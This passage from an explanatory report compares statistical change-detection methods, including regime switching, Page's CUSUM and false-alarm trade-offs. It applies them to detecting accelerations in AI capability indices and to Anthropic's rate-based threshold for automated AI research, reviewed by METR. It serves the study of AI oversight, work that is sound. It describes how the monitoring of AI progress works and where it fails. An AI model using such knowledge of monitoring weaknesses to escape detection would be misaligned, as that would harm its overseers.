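Most of the advantage comes from knowing the old rate. When the analyst fixes it at 2, an underestimated old rate can no longer explain a run of high gains. Knowing the new rate as well helps mainly in the first quarter or two after the change, though a warning may be useful only that early.

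The speed of detection therefore depends on the assumed growth rates being right. If growth rose from 2 to 3 points a quarter and every later gain were exactly 3, no gain would favour either state. The probability of the fast state would rise only because the model assumes some chance of switching, reaching 0.29 after eight quarters and never passing one half. If growth instead rose to 8 points a quarter, the filter would raise the alarm at once, but its forecast could never exceed 3.9. A developer whose model was 8 points below a danger threshold would then plan for about two quarters before reaching it, when it would take only one.

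### One large release, and the benefit of hindsight

Suppose the gain of 5 came from a single unusually good model, and the next two gains were both 2. The probability of the fast state would still be 0.77 after quarter five, but would then fall to 0.28 and 0.06. An evaluator using an alarm threshold of 0.5 would raise a false alarm after quarter five and could withdraw it a quarter later.

These are filtered probabilities, which use only the data up to the quarter in question. A smoothed probability also uses later data. *Macroeconomic Regimes and Regime Shifts* (Hamilton, 2016) shows how to calculate it by starting from the last filtered probability and working backwards one quarter at a time. The filtered probability that quarter five was fast is 0.77 in both the example and the altered series that ends 5, 2, 2, because the two series are identical up to then. The smoothed probability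 for that quarter is 0.96 with all eight gains of the example, and 0.21 in the altered series.

Only filtered probabilities can serve as a warning, because smoothed probabilities use later data that nobody has when the decision is due. A chart of smoothed probabilities can therefore make a method seem to have detected a break much sooner than it did. The San Francisco Fed's *Have We Entered an Era of High Productivity Growth?* (2026) illustrates this with the productivity boom of the 1990s. With data through 2025, its model clearly places the late 1990s in a high-growth regime. When the data are cut off at 1997, the probabilities are rising but much less clear, even though the model still uses revised figures that nobody had at the time.

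As a compromise, the evaluator can wait one quarter and smooth the probability with just that quarter's data. In the altered series, this lowers the probability for quarter five from 0.77 to 0.39, so the evaluator avoids the false alarm. In the original series, the probability stays at 0.77, but the alarm comes at the end of quarter six, when the dangerous capability arrives, so waiting removes all of the lead time.

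### Estimating the rates

An analyst who doesn't know the growth rates, the noise or the transition probabilities can estimate them by maximum likelihood, which means choosing the values that make the observed series most probable. The denominator of the update step is the probability density of the new gain given all the earlier ones, so the filter supplies what the method needs. The log-likelihood is the sum of the logarithms of these denominators:

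$$L = \sum_t \ln\big[\hat q_t\, f_F(x_t) + (1-\hat q_t)\, f_S(x_t)\big].$$

The EM algorithm is one way to maximize the likelihood. It starts from a guess at all the parameters and calculates the smoothed probability of each state in each quarter. It then re-estimates each state's growth rate as an average of the gains, weighted by those probabilities, and repeats both steps until the estimates barely change. The result can be only a local maximum, so Hamilton recommends trying many starting points.

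The method will return two states even if the series has only one. The standard critical values don't apply to a test for the second state, because the transition probabilities have no effect on the data if the two growth rates are equal. A test for a break at an unknown date has a similar problem.

Even when there are two states, they may not be the ones the analyst wants. If releases are irregular, a maximum likelihood fit could easily separate quarters with a major release from quarters without one, and the analyst would learn nothing about the trend.

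### How the method has performed on recessions

The longest record of these models in live use comes from dating recessions. In the United States, a committee of the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) decides when recessions began and ended, often long afterwards. For example, it announced the end of the 2001 recession in July 2003. Since 2005, Hamilton has published a competing index based only on GDP growth. The index signals a recession when the probability of recession, smoothed with one extra quarter of data, rises above 67%, and signals its end when the probability falls below 33%.

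The index's two states are about as hard to tell apart as those in the example. Average annual growth is 3.9% in expansions and −1.5% in recessions, a gap of 1.7 standard deviations of the noise, compared with 2 in the example. GDP grew in 19 of the 45 recession quarters in an earlier sample.

Marcelle Chauvet and Hamilton also simulated the rule for earlier decades, using the figures available at each date. In the simulated and live records together, the rule declared all eight recessions that the NBER recognizes between 1970 and 2020, with no false alarms. But the declarations came roughly 4 to 14 months after the end of the quarter that the index gives as the recession's start. The rule declared the 2001 recession in February 2002, three months after it had ended. It declared the 2020 recession on 30 July of that year, and later dated its end to the second quarter. Neither declaration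 gave advance warning, although the method was fitted to decades of data that included several earlier recessions.

Models with more inputs do somewhat better. In *Identifying Business Cycle Turning Points in Real Time*, Chauvet and Piger simulated 40 years of using their model and found that it identified turning points systematically sooner than the NBER, with few false positives. This advantage may be less consistent for the starts of recessions. *Real Time Probabilities of Recession* found that a model combining monthly sales, income, employment and industrial production would have identified the start of two out of four recessions before the NBER did.

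Productivity growth is a closer parallel to AI progress, because in both cases the question is whether a positive growth rate has risen. The Cleveland Fed's *Is High Productivity Growth Returning?* (2025) uses a model with trend growth of 1.3% a year in one state and 3.0% in the other. The model would have detected the 1997 acceleration and the 2005 slowdown within about two years of each, using only the data available at the time. It would also have given several early signals that later data did not support, mostly around major economic turning points such as the 2007–2009 recession.

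Data revisions can change these probabilities a great deal. In August 2024, the model still placed the economy in the low-growth state. By November, the statistical agencies had raised their estimate of productivity growth since late 2019 by 0.21 percentage points a year and made larger revisions to the model's other inputs, and the probability of high growth was 41%. Revisions to the ECI could have the same effect on a model fitted to it.

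### The recurrence objection

The main objection to using these models on AI is that AI progress may enter a regime nobody has seen before. Hamilton points out that only observations from inside a regime can inform estimates of how the series behaves there. US recessions have enough in common that data from past ones help to recognize the next, but even the 11 since World War II provide only about 50 quarters of data, enough to estimate one or two quantities fairly well. For AI, the ECI shows one reasonably well-supported change of rate, in 2024, and no return to the earlier rate.

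The example series has only one switch, which gives little information about how long each state lasts. Even an analyst who knew the state in every quarter would have only four slow quarters, three of them followed by another slow quarter, and three fast quarters whose next quarter is known, each followed by another fast quarter. The maximum-likelihood estimates of the probability of staying in the same state would be 3/4 for slow growth and 1 for fast growth, so the model would imply that slow growth lasts four quarters on average and fast growth never ends.

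The fall in output in the second quarter of 2020 was unlike any in the model's history, and including it badly distorted the estimates. Hamilton considered adding a third regime for that quarter alone, but instead stopped updating the parameters. The index still identified the recession, because an extreme fall fits the recession state better than the expansion state. A dramatic acceleration in AI would likewise push a two-state model towards its fast state, but the model would understate the new rate.

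One reply is to drop the requirement that regimes recur. If the fast state is absorbing, meaning that the series never leaves it after entering, the model describes a permanent change. In the example this hardly alters the warning, and the probability of the fast state after quarter five is still 0.77. That probability can still fall if the next two gains are both 2, because the series may never have entered the fast state. Siddhartha Chib extended the idea to a sequence of regimes, each with a newly drawn growth rate, in which the series never returns to a regime it has left. Hamilton notes, though, that it is unclear how to forecast with such a model, since the forecast has to account for regimes that haven't begun.

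An informative prior can fill that gap. Hashem Pesaran and colleagues proposed drawing future regimes from a distribution based on the size and duration of past breaks. With one or two past breaks in AI, that distribution would mostly reflect the analyst's judgement, but it doesn't have to be precise. If the analyst in the example knows the slow rate and expects the new one to be 4, give or take 1, the two-way probability is 0.72 after quarter five and 0.99 after quarter eight, almost the same as when both rates are known. The objection is therefore a smaller problem for the alarm than for the forecast of the new rate of progress. The alarm depends more on the old rate, which the analyst can estimate from past data, though only roughly if the series is short.

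An analyst could get more data by pooling results from several developers. If the companies share the same slow and fast rates but switch at different dates, each switch adds evidence about the rates and about how long regimes last. Alternatively, the analyst can assume a single state for the whole industry. Then, if two developers both gain 4 points in a quarter and their noise is independent, the odds of the fast state rise 55-fold, compared with 7.4-fold for one developer. The Cleveland Fed's model does something similar by combining productivity with wages and consumption. But AI companies quickly adopt one another's methods, so five companies switching to reasoning models within a year is closer to one observation of a switch than to five.

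### Uses on AI progress

No published work appears to fit a Markov-switching model to AI capability scores. The closest is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026), which models METR's time horizons as the product of two technologies, base models and reasoning, each with its own growth curve, but has no hidden states or transition probabilities. S-shaped curves fitted best by a wide margin among the three types tested. They also fitted better than METR's exponential trend, but they had more parameters, and the comparison used only the data the curves were fitted to.

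In February, the model forecast that capabilities would level off in the near future, largely because it assumes that progress will plateau without another breakthrough on the scale of reasoning. In November, METR reported that abilities relevant to AI research were improving rapidly. A switching model would have given a further breakthrough some probability each quarter, but the analyst would have had to choose that probability with only one earlier breakthrough as a guide.

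Economists have used switching models to study AI's possible effects on the economy. Based on output per hour of work, the San Francisco Fed estimated a 57% probability that the US was in a high-growth regime at the end of 2025. The estimate was only 21% with a measure that also accounts for equipment and other inputs. Neither figure identifies a cause. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the recent pickup in productivity probably reflects factors that predate the spread of generative AI.

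## How long detection takes and how often alarms are false

Of the methods covered so far, the fastest raised an alarm in the fifth quarter of the example series and the slowest in the ninth. We can't rank the methods by these dates alone, because an analyst can make any detector faster by accepting more false alarms. A fair comparison needs to measure both how long each method takes to detect a break and how often its alarms are false.

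### Average run length

For false alarms, the usual number is the average run length (ARL), the average number of observations before an alarm if nothing ever changes. If the alarm comes at observation $T$,

$$\text{ARL} = \mathbb{E}_\infty[T],$$

where the subscript means that the change never happens. (The "run length" in Bayesian online detection is a different quantity, the number of observations since the last change.) The reciprocal of the ARL is the false-alarm rate, as Xie and colleagues note. With quarterly data, an ARL of 40 means about one false alarm in ten years.

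A detector with an average run length (ARL) of 40 quarters runs for ten years on average before its first false alarm, but that alarm can come much sooner. The chance of a false alarm is usually about the same in every quarter, so this detector has roughly a 10% chance of one in its first year and a 63% chance within ten years.

A detector with a finite ARL will eventually raise a false alarm. Chu and colleagues limited the chance of ever raising one to 5%, but their kind of boundary delayed the alarm in the example until the ninth quarter. Most researchers working on fast detection instead accept occasional false alarms.

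### Page's CUSUM rule

The first detectors came from factories. In the 1920s, Shewhart proposed raising an alarm whenever a single measurement fell outside fixed limits. Halme and Koivunen (2026), in *Multi-stream Quickest Change Detection*, point out that this rule ignores all earlier measurements, which can make it very slow to detect small changes. In 1954, Page proposed adding the evidence up. For quarterly gains $x_n$, Page's CUSUM rule is

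$$S_n = \max(0,\; S_{n-1} + x_n - r), \qquad S_0 = 0,$$

with an alarm when $S_n$ reaches a chosen level. The reference value $r$ lies halfway between the old growth rate and the new one, so here it is 3. While growth is slow, a typical quarter pulls the sum down by 1 point, though never below zero. Once growth is fast, a typical quarter pushes it up by 1.

| Quarter | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
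|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain | 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 5 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Gain minus 3 | −2 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| CUSUM | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |

With an alarm level of 2, the alarm comes in quarter five, the first quarter of faster growth. With a level of 4, it comes in quarter eight. The delays are one and four quarters if the first fast quarter counts as one, or zero and three if counting starts at zero, as some authors do. If the dangerous capability arrives at the end of quarter six, as in the earlier scenario, the level-2 alarm leaves one quarter to prepare and the level-4 alarm is two quarters late.

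Without the reset to zero, a running total of the same numbers would be −4 after the fourth quarter, and four quarters of fast growth would only bring it back to zero. A longer slow period would push the total further below zero, so it would take longer to return to zero.

Page's rule amounts to a likelihood calculation. When the noise is 1, each point in the sum multiplies the odds of fast growth by 7.4, as in the regime-switching filter. The rule also requires much the same information as that filter, namely both growth rates and the size of the noise.

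### The shortest possible delay

In 1971, Gary Lorden asked how fast any rule could be. Bartroff and Tartakovsky (2024), in *Beyond boundaries*, give an account of this work, which treated detection as a contest against the worst case. Among all rules with at least a given ARL, Lorden looked for the one with the shortest average delay, supposing that the change comes at the least convenient date and after the least helpful data. When false alarms are rare, the best achievable delay is about

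$$\text{delay} \approx \frac{\ln(\text{ARL})}{I}, \qquad I = \frac{(\mu_1-\mu_0)^2}{2\sigma^2},$$

where $\mu_0$ and $\mu_1$ are the old and new growth rates. $I$ is the information in each observation, meaning the average amount by which one gain after the change raises the logarithm of the odds. Lorden showed that Page's rule comes close to this limit, and Moustakides later proved that by Lorden's measure no rule is better.

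An evaluator who accepts one false alarm in ten years has an ARL of 40 quarters, and $\ln 40$ is about 3.7. In the example, growth rises from 2 to 4 and the noise is 1, so $I$ is 2 and the delay is about 1.8 quarters. If the noise were 2, $I$ would fall to 0.5 and the delay would rise to about 7.4 quarters, almost two years.

The formula is only approximate when false alarms are fairly common. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) tested a more refined formula for a related Bayesian rule. When about 12% of alarms were false, the formula gave an average delay of 10.3 observations, while simulations gave 6.9. The two figures were closer when false alarms were rarer.

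For Page's rule, exact figures are available. Page judged it by two averages, according to *Change, dependence, and discovery* (2025): the ARL, and the time to an alarm when the change is there from the start. The software company SAS publishes tables of both. The second average is also the worst case, because a sum that already stands above zero when the change comes has a head start. These are the entries that fit the example:

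| Noise | Alarm level, in points | Quarters to a false alarm | Average delay, in quarters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 35 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 2 | 259 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 3 | 1,963 | 3.8 |
| 2 | 4 | 39 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 6 | 118 | 6.4 |
| 2 | 8 | 335 | 8.4 |

At one false alarm in about ten years, Lorden's formula gives the right delay when the noise is 1 but greatly overestimates it when the noise is 2. The true delay in that case is 4.5 quarters, which is still more than a year. In the example, the alarm at level 2 in quarter five came after a shorter delay than the average of 2.7 quarters because the first fast gain happened to be 5.

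The delay grows only with the logarithm of the ARL, so making false alarms rarer can add little delay. Going from one false alarm every ten years to one every hundred years adds about one quarter when the noise is 1, and about four when it is 2. An evaluator with precise scores can therefore make false alarms rare without waiting much longer to detect a break, while one with noisy scores has to choose between frequent false alarms and long delays.

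All these figures assume that the analyst knows both growth rates. Estimating the old rate from four quarters of data gives a standard error of 0.5 points, so the true rate could easily be 2.5 when the analyst believes it is 2. At noise 1 and level 2, the time to a false alarm then drops from 259 quarters to 39. Overestimating the new rate lengthens the delay in detection. If growth rises only to 3, the average delay at the same level is 10 quarters.

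The table's figures are also calculated as if the noise in successive gains were independent, which is too pessimistic when most of it is measurement error. A sum of consecutive gains contains only the errors in the first and last scores, because the errors in between cancel. The sum then varies less than it would with independent noise, so false alarms are rarer than the table shows.

### A simulated acceleration

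Ho and colleagues ran the only simulation so far of this problem with data that resemble AI benchmark scores. In it, models improve by about 0.55 index units a year until a chosen date, such as the start of 2027, and several times as fast afterwards. New benchmarks get steadily harder throughout. In their illustrative settings, 600 models appear over ten years, scattered around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.05 units, about a month's progress. They test each model on a random quarter of the 30 benchmarks and discard scores too close to 0% or 100%.

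The detector estimates every model's ability from the benchmark scores alone, then applies the same single-bend test used in the historical analysis of the 2024 acceleration. Ho and colleagues varied the size of the acceleration (2, 4 or 8 times), the noise (from half to four times the baseline) and the share of models that sped up (a quarter or all).

The detector found a doubling within two to three months when noise was at its baseline level and every model accelerated. Noise had the largest effect, and raising it from the lowest setting to the highest made detection 4.1 times slower on average. Detection was 27% faster when all models accelerated than when a quarter did. The size of the acceleration made little difference, which surprised the researchers.

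When Ho and colleagues removed the acceleration, the detector still reported an acceleration in 38% of cases on average. This false alarm rate ranged from 14% to 54%, depending on the noise and the length of the observation window. They concluded that the method is useful for flagging possible accelerations, but an evaluator should combine it with other evidence.

Some of the quick detections at high noise may be due to chance. By Lorden's formula, eight times the noise should make detection 64 times slower if the rate of false alarms stays the same. That rate probably rose here, because Ho and colleagues compared the slope ratio with a fixed threshold, which a noisier estimate crosses more often by chance. Raising the threshold to keep false alarms down would have made detection slower.

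Acceleration is also easier to detect in the simulated data than it would be in real data. The simulation has sixty models a year, all close to the trend, so 10 to 15 appeared in the two to three months it took to detect a doubling. In reality, most new models are smaller or cheaper than the best. Epoch AI's frontier series had 17 record-setting models in four years, which is about one in the same period. The simulated acceleration is a single sharp bend, whereas Epoch AI acknowledges that real ones may be gradual and need other methods.

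### What an alarm is worth

The probability that an alarm is true depends on how common real accelerations are. Suppose one window of data in five contains a real acceleration and the detector catches 90% of them. Out of 100 windows, 20 contain an acceleration, and the detector catches 18. Of the 80 windows without one, 38%, or about 30, set off a false alarm. So 18 of about 48 alarms are true, or 37%.

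The result changes a good deal with the assumptions:

| Quiet windows that set off an alarm | True alarms, if 1 window in 5 has an acceleration | True alarms, if 1 in 20 does |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 62% | 25% |
| 38% | 37% | 11% |
| 54% | 29% | 8% |

The absence of an alarm from such a detector is more informative than an alarm. At the middle false-alarm rate, an alarm raises the chance of an acceleration from 20% to 37%, while no alarm lowers it to 4%. After a first alarm, a second from an independent series would raise the chance to 58%. Two indices that share models and benchmarks are not independent, so an alarm from the second would raise the chance by less.

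False-alarm figures from other fields often have a different denominator. Besbes and colleagues reported that 12.5% of Mozilla's alert groups were false, which is a share of alarms, not of quiet periods. Engineers had confirmed 56% of the groups and not yet settled the other 31%, so 18% of the settled groups were false. An engineer spent about four working days ruling out one false alert. Besbes and colleagues also cite an earlier study of the database company MongoDB, whose original detection system had false-positive rates as high as 99%.

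### Watching many benchmarks

An evaluator who wants to miss nothing may put a detector on every benchmark. Suppose there are 20 detectors with independent errors, and each averages 40 quarters between false alarms (an ARL of 40 quarters). In any quarter, the chance that at least one raises a false alarm is about 40%, and the evaluator can expect a false alarm every six months on average.

The simplest remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the permitted rate of false alarms equally among the series. To keep the overall rate at one false alarm in ten years, each of the 20 detectors needs an ARL of 800 quarters. Going by the SAS tables, this lengthens the average delay from about 1.8 quarters to 3.3 when the noise is 1, and from 4.5 to about 10 when it is 2. Mozilla's alarm system, which covers thousands of series, flags a change in a series only if the t-statistic is above 7, where about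 2 would do for a single test, and the change is more than 2%.

Scientists who run many tests at once often control the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported findings that are false. Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025) prove in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection* that this approach doesn't carry over directly to continuous monitoring. Even if nothing ever changes, a detector with a finite average run length (ARL) eventually raises an alarm. An evaluator who waits for that alarm and reports it has made only false discoveries, even if the alarm took 10,000 observations to arrive.

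One paper proposes dividing the accepted error rate by the expected length of the monitoring. An evaluator who plans to watch for 40 quarters on average and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% would set the limit at 0.1/40, or 0.0025 per quarter. That guarantees an ARL of at least 400 quarters when nothing changes. One of the paper's procedures also requires less evidence from each series when several move together. With 20 benchmarks, if five pass at once, each needs only a fifth of the evidence that a single benchmark would need alone. In simulations with fixed change dates, this procedure found more of the real changes, and found them sooner, than a CUSUM rule adjusted for the time spent monitoring.

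Part of the delay comes from trying to identify which series changed. Methods that test only whether any series has changed can combine moderate evidence from many series and raise an alarm earlier. Averaging benchmarks into a general index has a similar effect. If 20 equally noisy benchmarks speed up together, their average contains far less independent noise than any one of them. But if only one benchmark jumps, as in the earlier hacking example, the average moves by only a twentieth of the jump.

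An evaluator worried about particular dangers therefore does better to name a few series in advance than to watch everything. With three series instead of 20, the correction delays detection by about half a quarter when the noise is 1 and about two quarters when it is 2, according to Lorden's formula. An analyst who tries several methods or several versions of an index on the same data also needs a correction, but a full one would be too severe because the results are so closely related.

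### Choosing the alarm level by cost

The right ARL depends on how much harm a needless response would do compared with a late one. In the 1960s, Shiryaev worked out the best rule for an analyst who can state a prior probability for the date of the change and wants to minimize a weighted sum of false alarms and delay. The rule is to raise the alarm once the probability that the change has already happened passes a fixed level. If the analyst's assumptions are right, setting this level at 90% also ensures that at most one alarm in ten is false.

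A simple case shows how costs set the level. Suppose a needless response costs $N$, one more quarter of delay after a real change costs $L$, and next quarter's data will settle the question. If $p$ is the probability of a change, responding now has an expected cost of $(1-p)N$ and waiting has an expected cost of $pL$. Responding is cheaper when

$$p > \frac{N}{N+L}.$$

If a quarter's delay is three times as bad as a needless response, the evaluator should act when the probability of change reaches 25%. On the example series, the two-way Bayesian comparison gave a probability of 37% after quarter five, enough to raise an alarm immediately. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50%, and the comparison raises no alarm in all eight quarters. When new data will resolve less of the uncertainty, waiting is less useful, so the evaluator should act at a lower probability.

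The same formula shows that a detector as unreliable as the one in the simulation can still be useful. An alarm that is true 37% of the time justifies any response that would do less than about 60% as much harm as waiting. A few extra weeks of testing might well meet that condition, but halting a large training run might not. So a developer could set a low alarm level for extra testing and a higher one for halting a run, instead of looking for a single level that suits both.

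For Page's rule, the evaluator can compare the average harm from false alarms and from delay over many years, an approach that SAS calls economic design. Suppose growth changes once every 20 quarters on average and the noise is 1. At alarm level 1, the evaluator can expect 20/35, or 0.57, false alarms before each real change and a delay of 1.8 quarters. At level 2, the evaluator can expect 0.08 false alarms and a delay of 2.7 quarters. Moving from level 1 to level 2 avoids about half a false alarm and adds about one quarter of delay, which is worthwhile only if a false alarm is worse than two quarters of delay. Moving from level 2 to level 3 is worthwhile only if a false alarm is worse than 15 quarters of delay.

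With noise of 2, the least strict level in the table is the best choice as long as a false alarm is less harmful than a delay of 5.6 quarters. Noisy data justify tolerating more false alarms because avoiding them delays detection much more.

These calculations treat every quarter of delay as equally harmful. For a dangerous capability, the harm probably rises with each quarter, since a warning that arrives after the capability is of little use for preparation. Halme and Koivunen describe a version of Page's rule for harm that grows exponentially, which adds a constant to the sum at every step. If each quarter of delay is twice as harmful as the one before, adding the constant in the example has the same effect as lowering the reference value from 3 to about 2.65. A run of gains slightly below 3 can slowly build towards an alarm, so the analyst has to raise the alarm level to keep the same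 ARL.

### The three families compared

The table sets the three families beside Page's rule. Delays count the first fast quarter as one.

| Method | What the analyst has to supply | Delay on the example | How it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural-break test, rerun every quarter | A critical value and a search range | 3 or 4 quarters, depending on the critical value | Needs several scores after the break; rerunning it multiplies false alarms |
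| Bayesian online detection, alarm at 50% | The chance of a change, a prior for growth rates, the noise | 4 quarters | Slow when the old rate is uncertain; the answer depends on the prior |
| Markov regime switching, alarm at 50% | Each state's growth rate, the chances of switching, the noise | 1 quarter | One strong release can set it off; it understates a new rate faster than any it contains |
| Page's CUSUM | Old and new growth rates, the noise | 1 quarter at level 2, 4 at level 4 | Slow if the change is smaller than assumed; many false alarms if the old rate is too low |

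These delays come with different false alarm rates. In the switching model, for example, a single gain of about 4.4 after a run of slow quarters is enough to cross 50%. Under slow growth, a gain that large occurs by chance in a little under 1% of quarters. Several moderately high gains in a row can also cross 50%.

The comparison of Bayesian detection with regime switching showed that most of the difference in speed comes from knowing the growth rates in advance. Estimating the current growth rate more precisely and reducing the noise in each score will therefore usually lead to earlier warnings than switching detectors would.

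The families of methods differ more when the assumptions are wrong. If the rate of improvement rises to only 3 points a quarter, the switching model can miss the change, whereas a structural-break test will find it once enough data have accumulated. If the rate jumps to 8, the developer can work out how little time is left only by using a method that estimates the new rate from the data.

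## The slope ratio and the threshold for automated AI research

Anthropic's threshold for automated AI research is unusual because a change in the rate of progress can trigger it. The slope ratio is then part of the evidence for whether stronger safeguards are due, so an error in it matters much more than in a study of past trends.

### A threshold that is a rate

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, describes two ways to reach the threshold. One is for Anthropic's models to become able to replace all its research scientists and engineers, at no more than five times the cost. The other is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, which requires both of these conditions:

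- Anthropic observes or expects overall capabilities to improve at double the rate it would otherwise expect, and at double the fastest rate it has sustained over at least three model generations without significant help from AI.
- It is plausible that automated research or engineering accounts for much of the doubling, as opposed to extra staff, computing power or general productivity, so that the trend would probably lead to even greater acceleration if it continued.

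Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. Suppose that in a normal year Anthropic trains with three times as much computing power and uses it three times as efficiently, for a ninefold gain. Doubling the rate would mean two ninefold gains in one year, or an 81-fold gain. Making researchers twice as productive would not be enough, because their work is only one input to progress.

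The baseline is always the rate of progress from the period before AI helped much. If Anthropic instead compared each year with the one before, a lasting doubling of that rate would give a ratio of 2 in the first year and 1 in the second, and the speedup would seem to have ended.

If Anthropic decides that it has crossed the threshold, it plans to do ambitious research into security against the best-resourced attackers, log and analyse all critical AI development, and systematically assess its models' alignment. If the public version of a risk report on such models leaves out important information, an outside reviewer must also examine a nearly complete copy. But Anthropic would pay for these measures, and it also judges the statistics and decides whether it has crossed the threshold.

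### The bend at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic introduced the slope ratio in April 2026, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a model that the company withheld from general release largely because of its hacking ability. A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a model. Anthropic had previously used a set of research tasks to show that its models fell short of the threshold, but Mythos Preview did too well on them to show this.

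Anthropic looked at the trend in general capability. AI could hardly be accelerating progress if progress had not accelerated, but if it had, Anthropic would need to find out why. AI could still be doing much of the research at a company with steady progress if new ideas were also becoming harder to find. But the reasoning holds for the policy's second route, which concerns only acceleration.

Anthropic measured the trend with the Anthropic ECI (AECI), its own version of Epoch AI's index. The AECI draws on about 300 models, most of them from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal. Only a few models and benchmarks link the internal and public scores, so AECI values are not comparable with public ECI values. Anthropic built a frontier series from the best configuration of each of its own models. It then placed a break at each of the three models before Mythos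 Preview in turn, fitted separate lines before and after the break, and calculated the slope ratio.

The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3, depending on the breakpoint. The example series shows why. Its gains through the fifth quarter are 1, 3, 2, 2 and 5. With a break after the fourth quarter, the average gain is 2 before and 5 after, a ratio of 2.5. Moving the break back one quarter lowers the ratio to 1.75, and moving it back two quarters lowers it to 1.5. All three ratios are above 1 only because of the last gain, and each earlier breakpoint averages that gain with one more ordinary quarter.

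To check for false alarms, Anthropic recalculated the whole index at each earlier release date, using only the data it had then. If every new model had looked like a trend break when it came out, the bend at Mythos Preview would have meant little. This is a good check, but the history is too short to establish a low false-alarm rate. Anthropic later described the trend before Mythos Preview as a line through eight models. Even if none of eight releases had caused a false alarm, the true rate could be as high as 31% per release, because at that rate there would still be a 5% chance of eight releases in a row without one.

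Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty. Most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview, which left a large margin of error in its score. Another reasonable selection could also have made the bend larger or smaller.

### Why Anthropic did not credit AI

Anthropic accepted that its trend had bent upward, but gave four reasons for concluding that AI had not doubled the company's rate of progress. The most direct was that the people responsible for the gains Anthropic could identify confirmed in interviews that they had made them without significant help from the AI models of the time. Anthropic kept the details secret, though it shared more of them with outside reviewers.

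Anthropic also pointed out that the slope measures past progress. Any AI help in building Mythos Preview came from earlier, weaker models, so the bend can't show how much Mythos Preview will speed up the development of its successors. That is a reason not to attribute the bend to Mythos Preview, but Anthropic would still have crossed the threshold already if earlier models had doubled the rate of progress.

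Another reason was that higher productivity does not speed up progress by the same factor. Technical staff estimated, on average, that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. Research also needs computing power to test ideas, and Anthropic calculated that this gain would less than double the overall rate of progress. Doubling it would take a productivity gain roughly ten times as large.

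Finally, the major discoveries first credited to the model proved less significant when examined. In some cases, a person had specified the plan and the model had reliably carried it out.

Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that the survey figure is very unlikely to be literally true. It would mean that AI helps as much as giving every employee four hours of work time for each hour that passes, including for meetings and thinking as well as coding. If the article is right, the survey was a poor measure of productivity, but Anthropic's conclusion that AI had not doubled progress is more likely to be correct.

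Anthropic's main evidence was its daily use of Mythos Preview. Its responsible scaling officer judged that the model was not close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones. In a survey of 18 staff, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on its tools. This evidence is mostly about full replacement, but AI could double the rate of progress without replacing anyone, although Anthropic thought that unlikely. Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed the threshold, but with less confidence than for any earlier model.

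METR had similar doubts about Anthropic's earlier risk report, from February 2026, which covered models up to Claude Opus 4.6. In its May 2026 review, METR agreed that the risk from automated research was very low but found the evidence inadequate. The staff survey was small, and Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a negative one. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility that research could accelerate greatly before full automation, and asked for indicators that would give earlier warning. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the February report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, including internal monitoring for signs of acceleration.

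### The models after Mythos Preview

The bend might have been a one-off jump, because the next model, Claude Opus 4.7, scored close to the old trend. That trend, fitted to frontier models up to Opus 4.6, rose by about 13.6 AECI points a year. According to Anthropic's figures, quoted in a comment on *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, Opus 4.7 was about 1 point above the trend, which was within the margin of error. Mythos Preview had been about 5.8 points above it, equal to about five months of progress at the old rate. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz inferred that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was a larger model.

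Opus 4.7 had no direct effect on the slope ratio because it scored lower than Mythos Preview and so never entered the frontier series. Anthropic (2026) reported in May that Opus 4.8 did not advance the frontier either. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 rated that model no more capable overall than Claude Mythos 5, which was released in June and also offered with extra safeguards as Claude Fable 5. Only the June model set a new record. The four releases from April to late July therefore added one point to the public frontier series, and the rule for building the series excluded the clearest evidence for a one-off jump.

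Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5 placed the model's AI research ability on the "expected trendline" and well below that of the company's engineers. But an expected trend can already include a recent acceleration, so a model could be on it while progress continues at twice the historical rate.

In August, Anthropic wrote in a risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast (Benzinga, 2026). It was less sure of this than before because its task-based tests had stopped registering improvements. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) states that the private version of the report put the central estimate of the speedup just below 2. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true factor above 2 plausible. METR read the private version and calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one of the company's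 leading indicators. It suggested that "roughly 2" would have been more informative than "less than 2". The gap between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in any published estimate of this kind.

Two later system cards gave lower estimates, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. The September card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave "at least" 1.5, and a card for one of Anthropic's Haiku models gave about 1.7. These figures don't show that progress had slowed. The first is a lower bound. METR later estimated 1.9, and Mowshowitz attributes the increase from 1.7 to the inclusion of newer internal models.

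### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR published a much closer examination on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked on it from 12 August to 29 October. They interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, but did not ask to try the unreleased models. METR accepted no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

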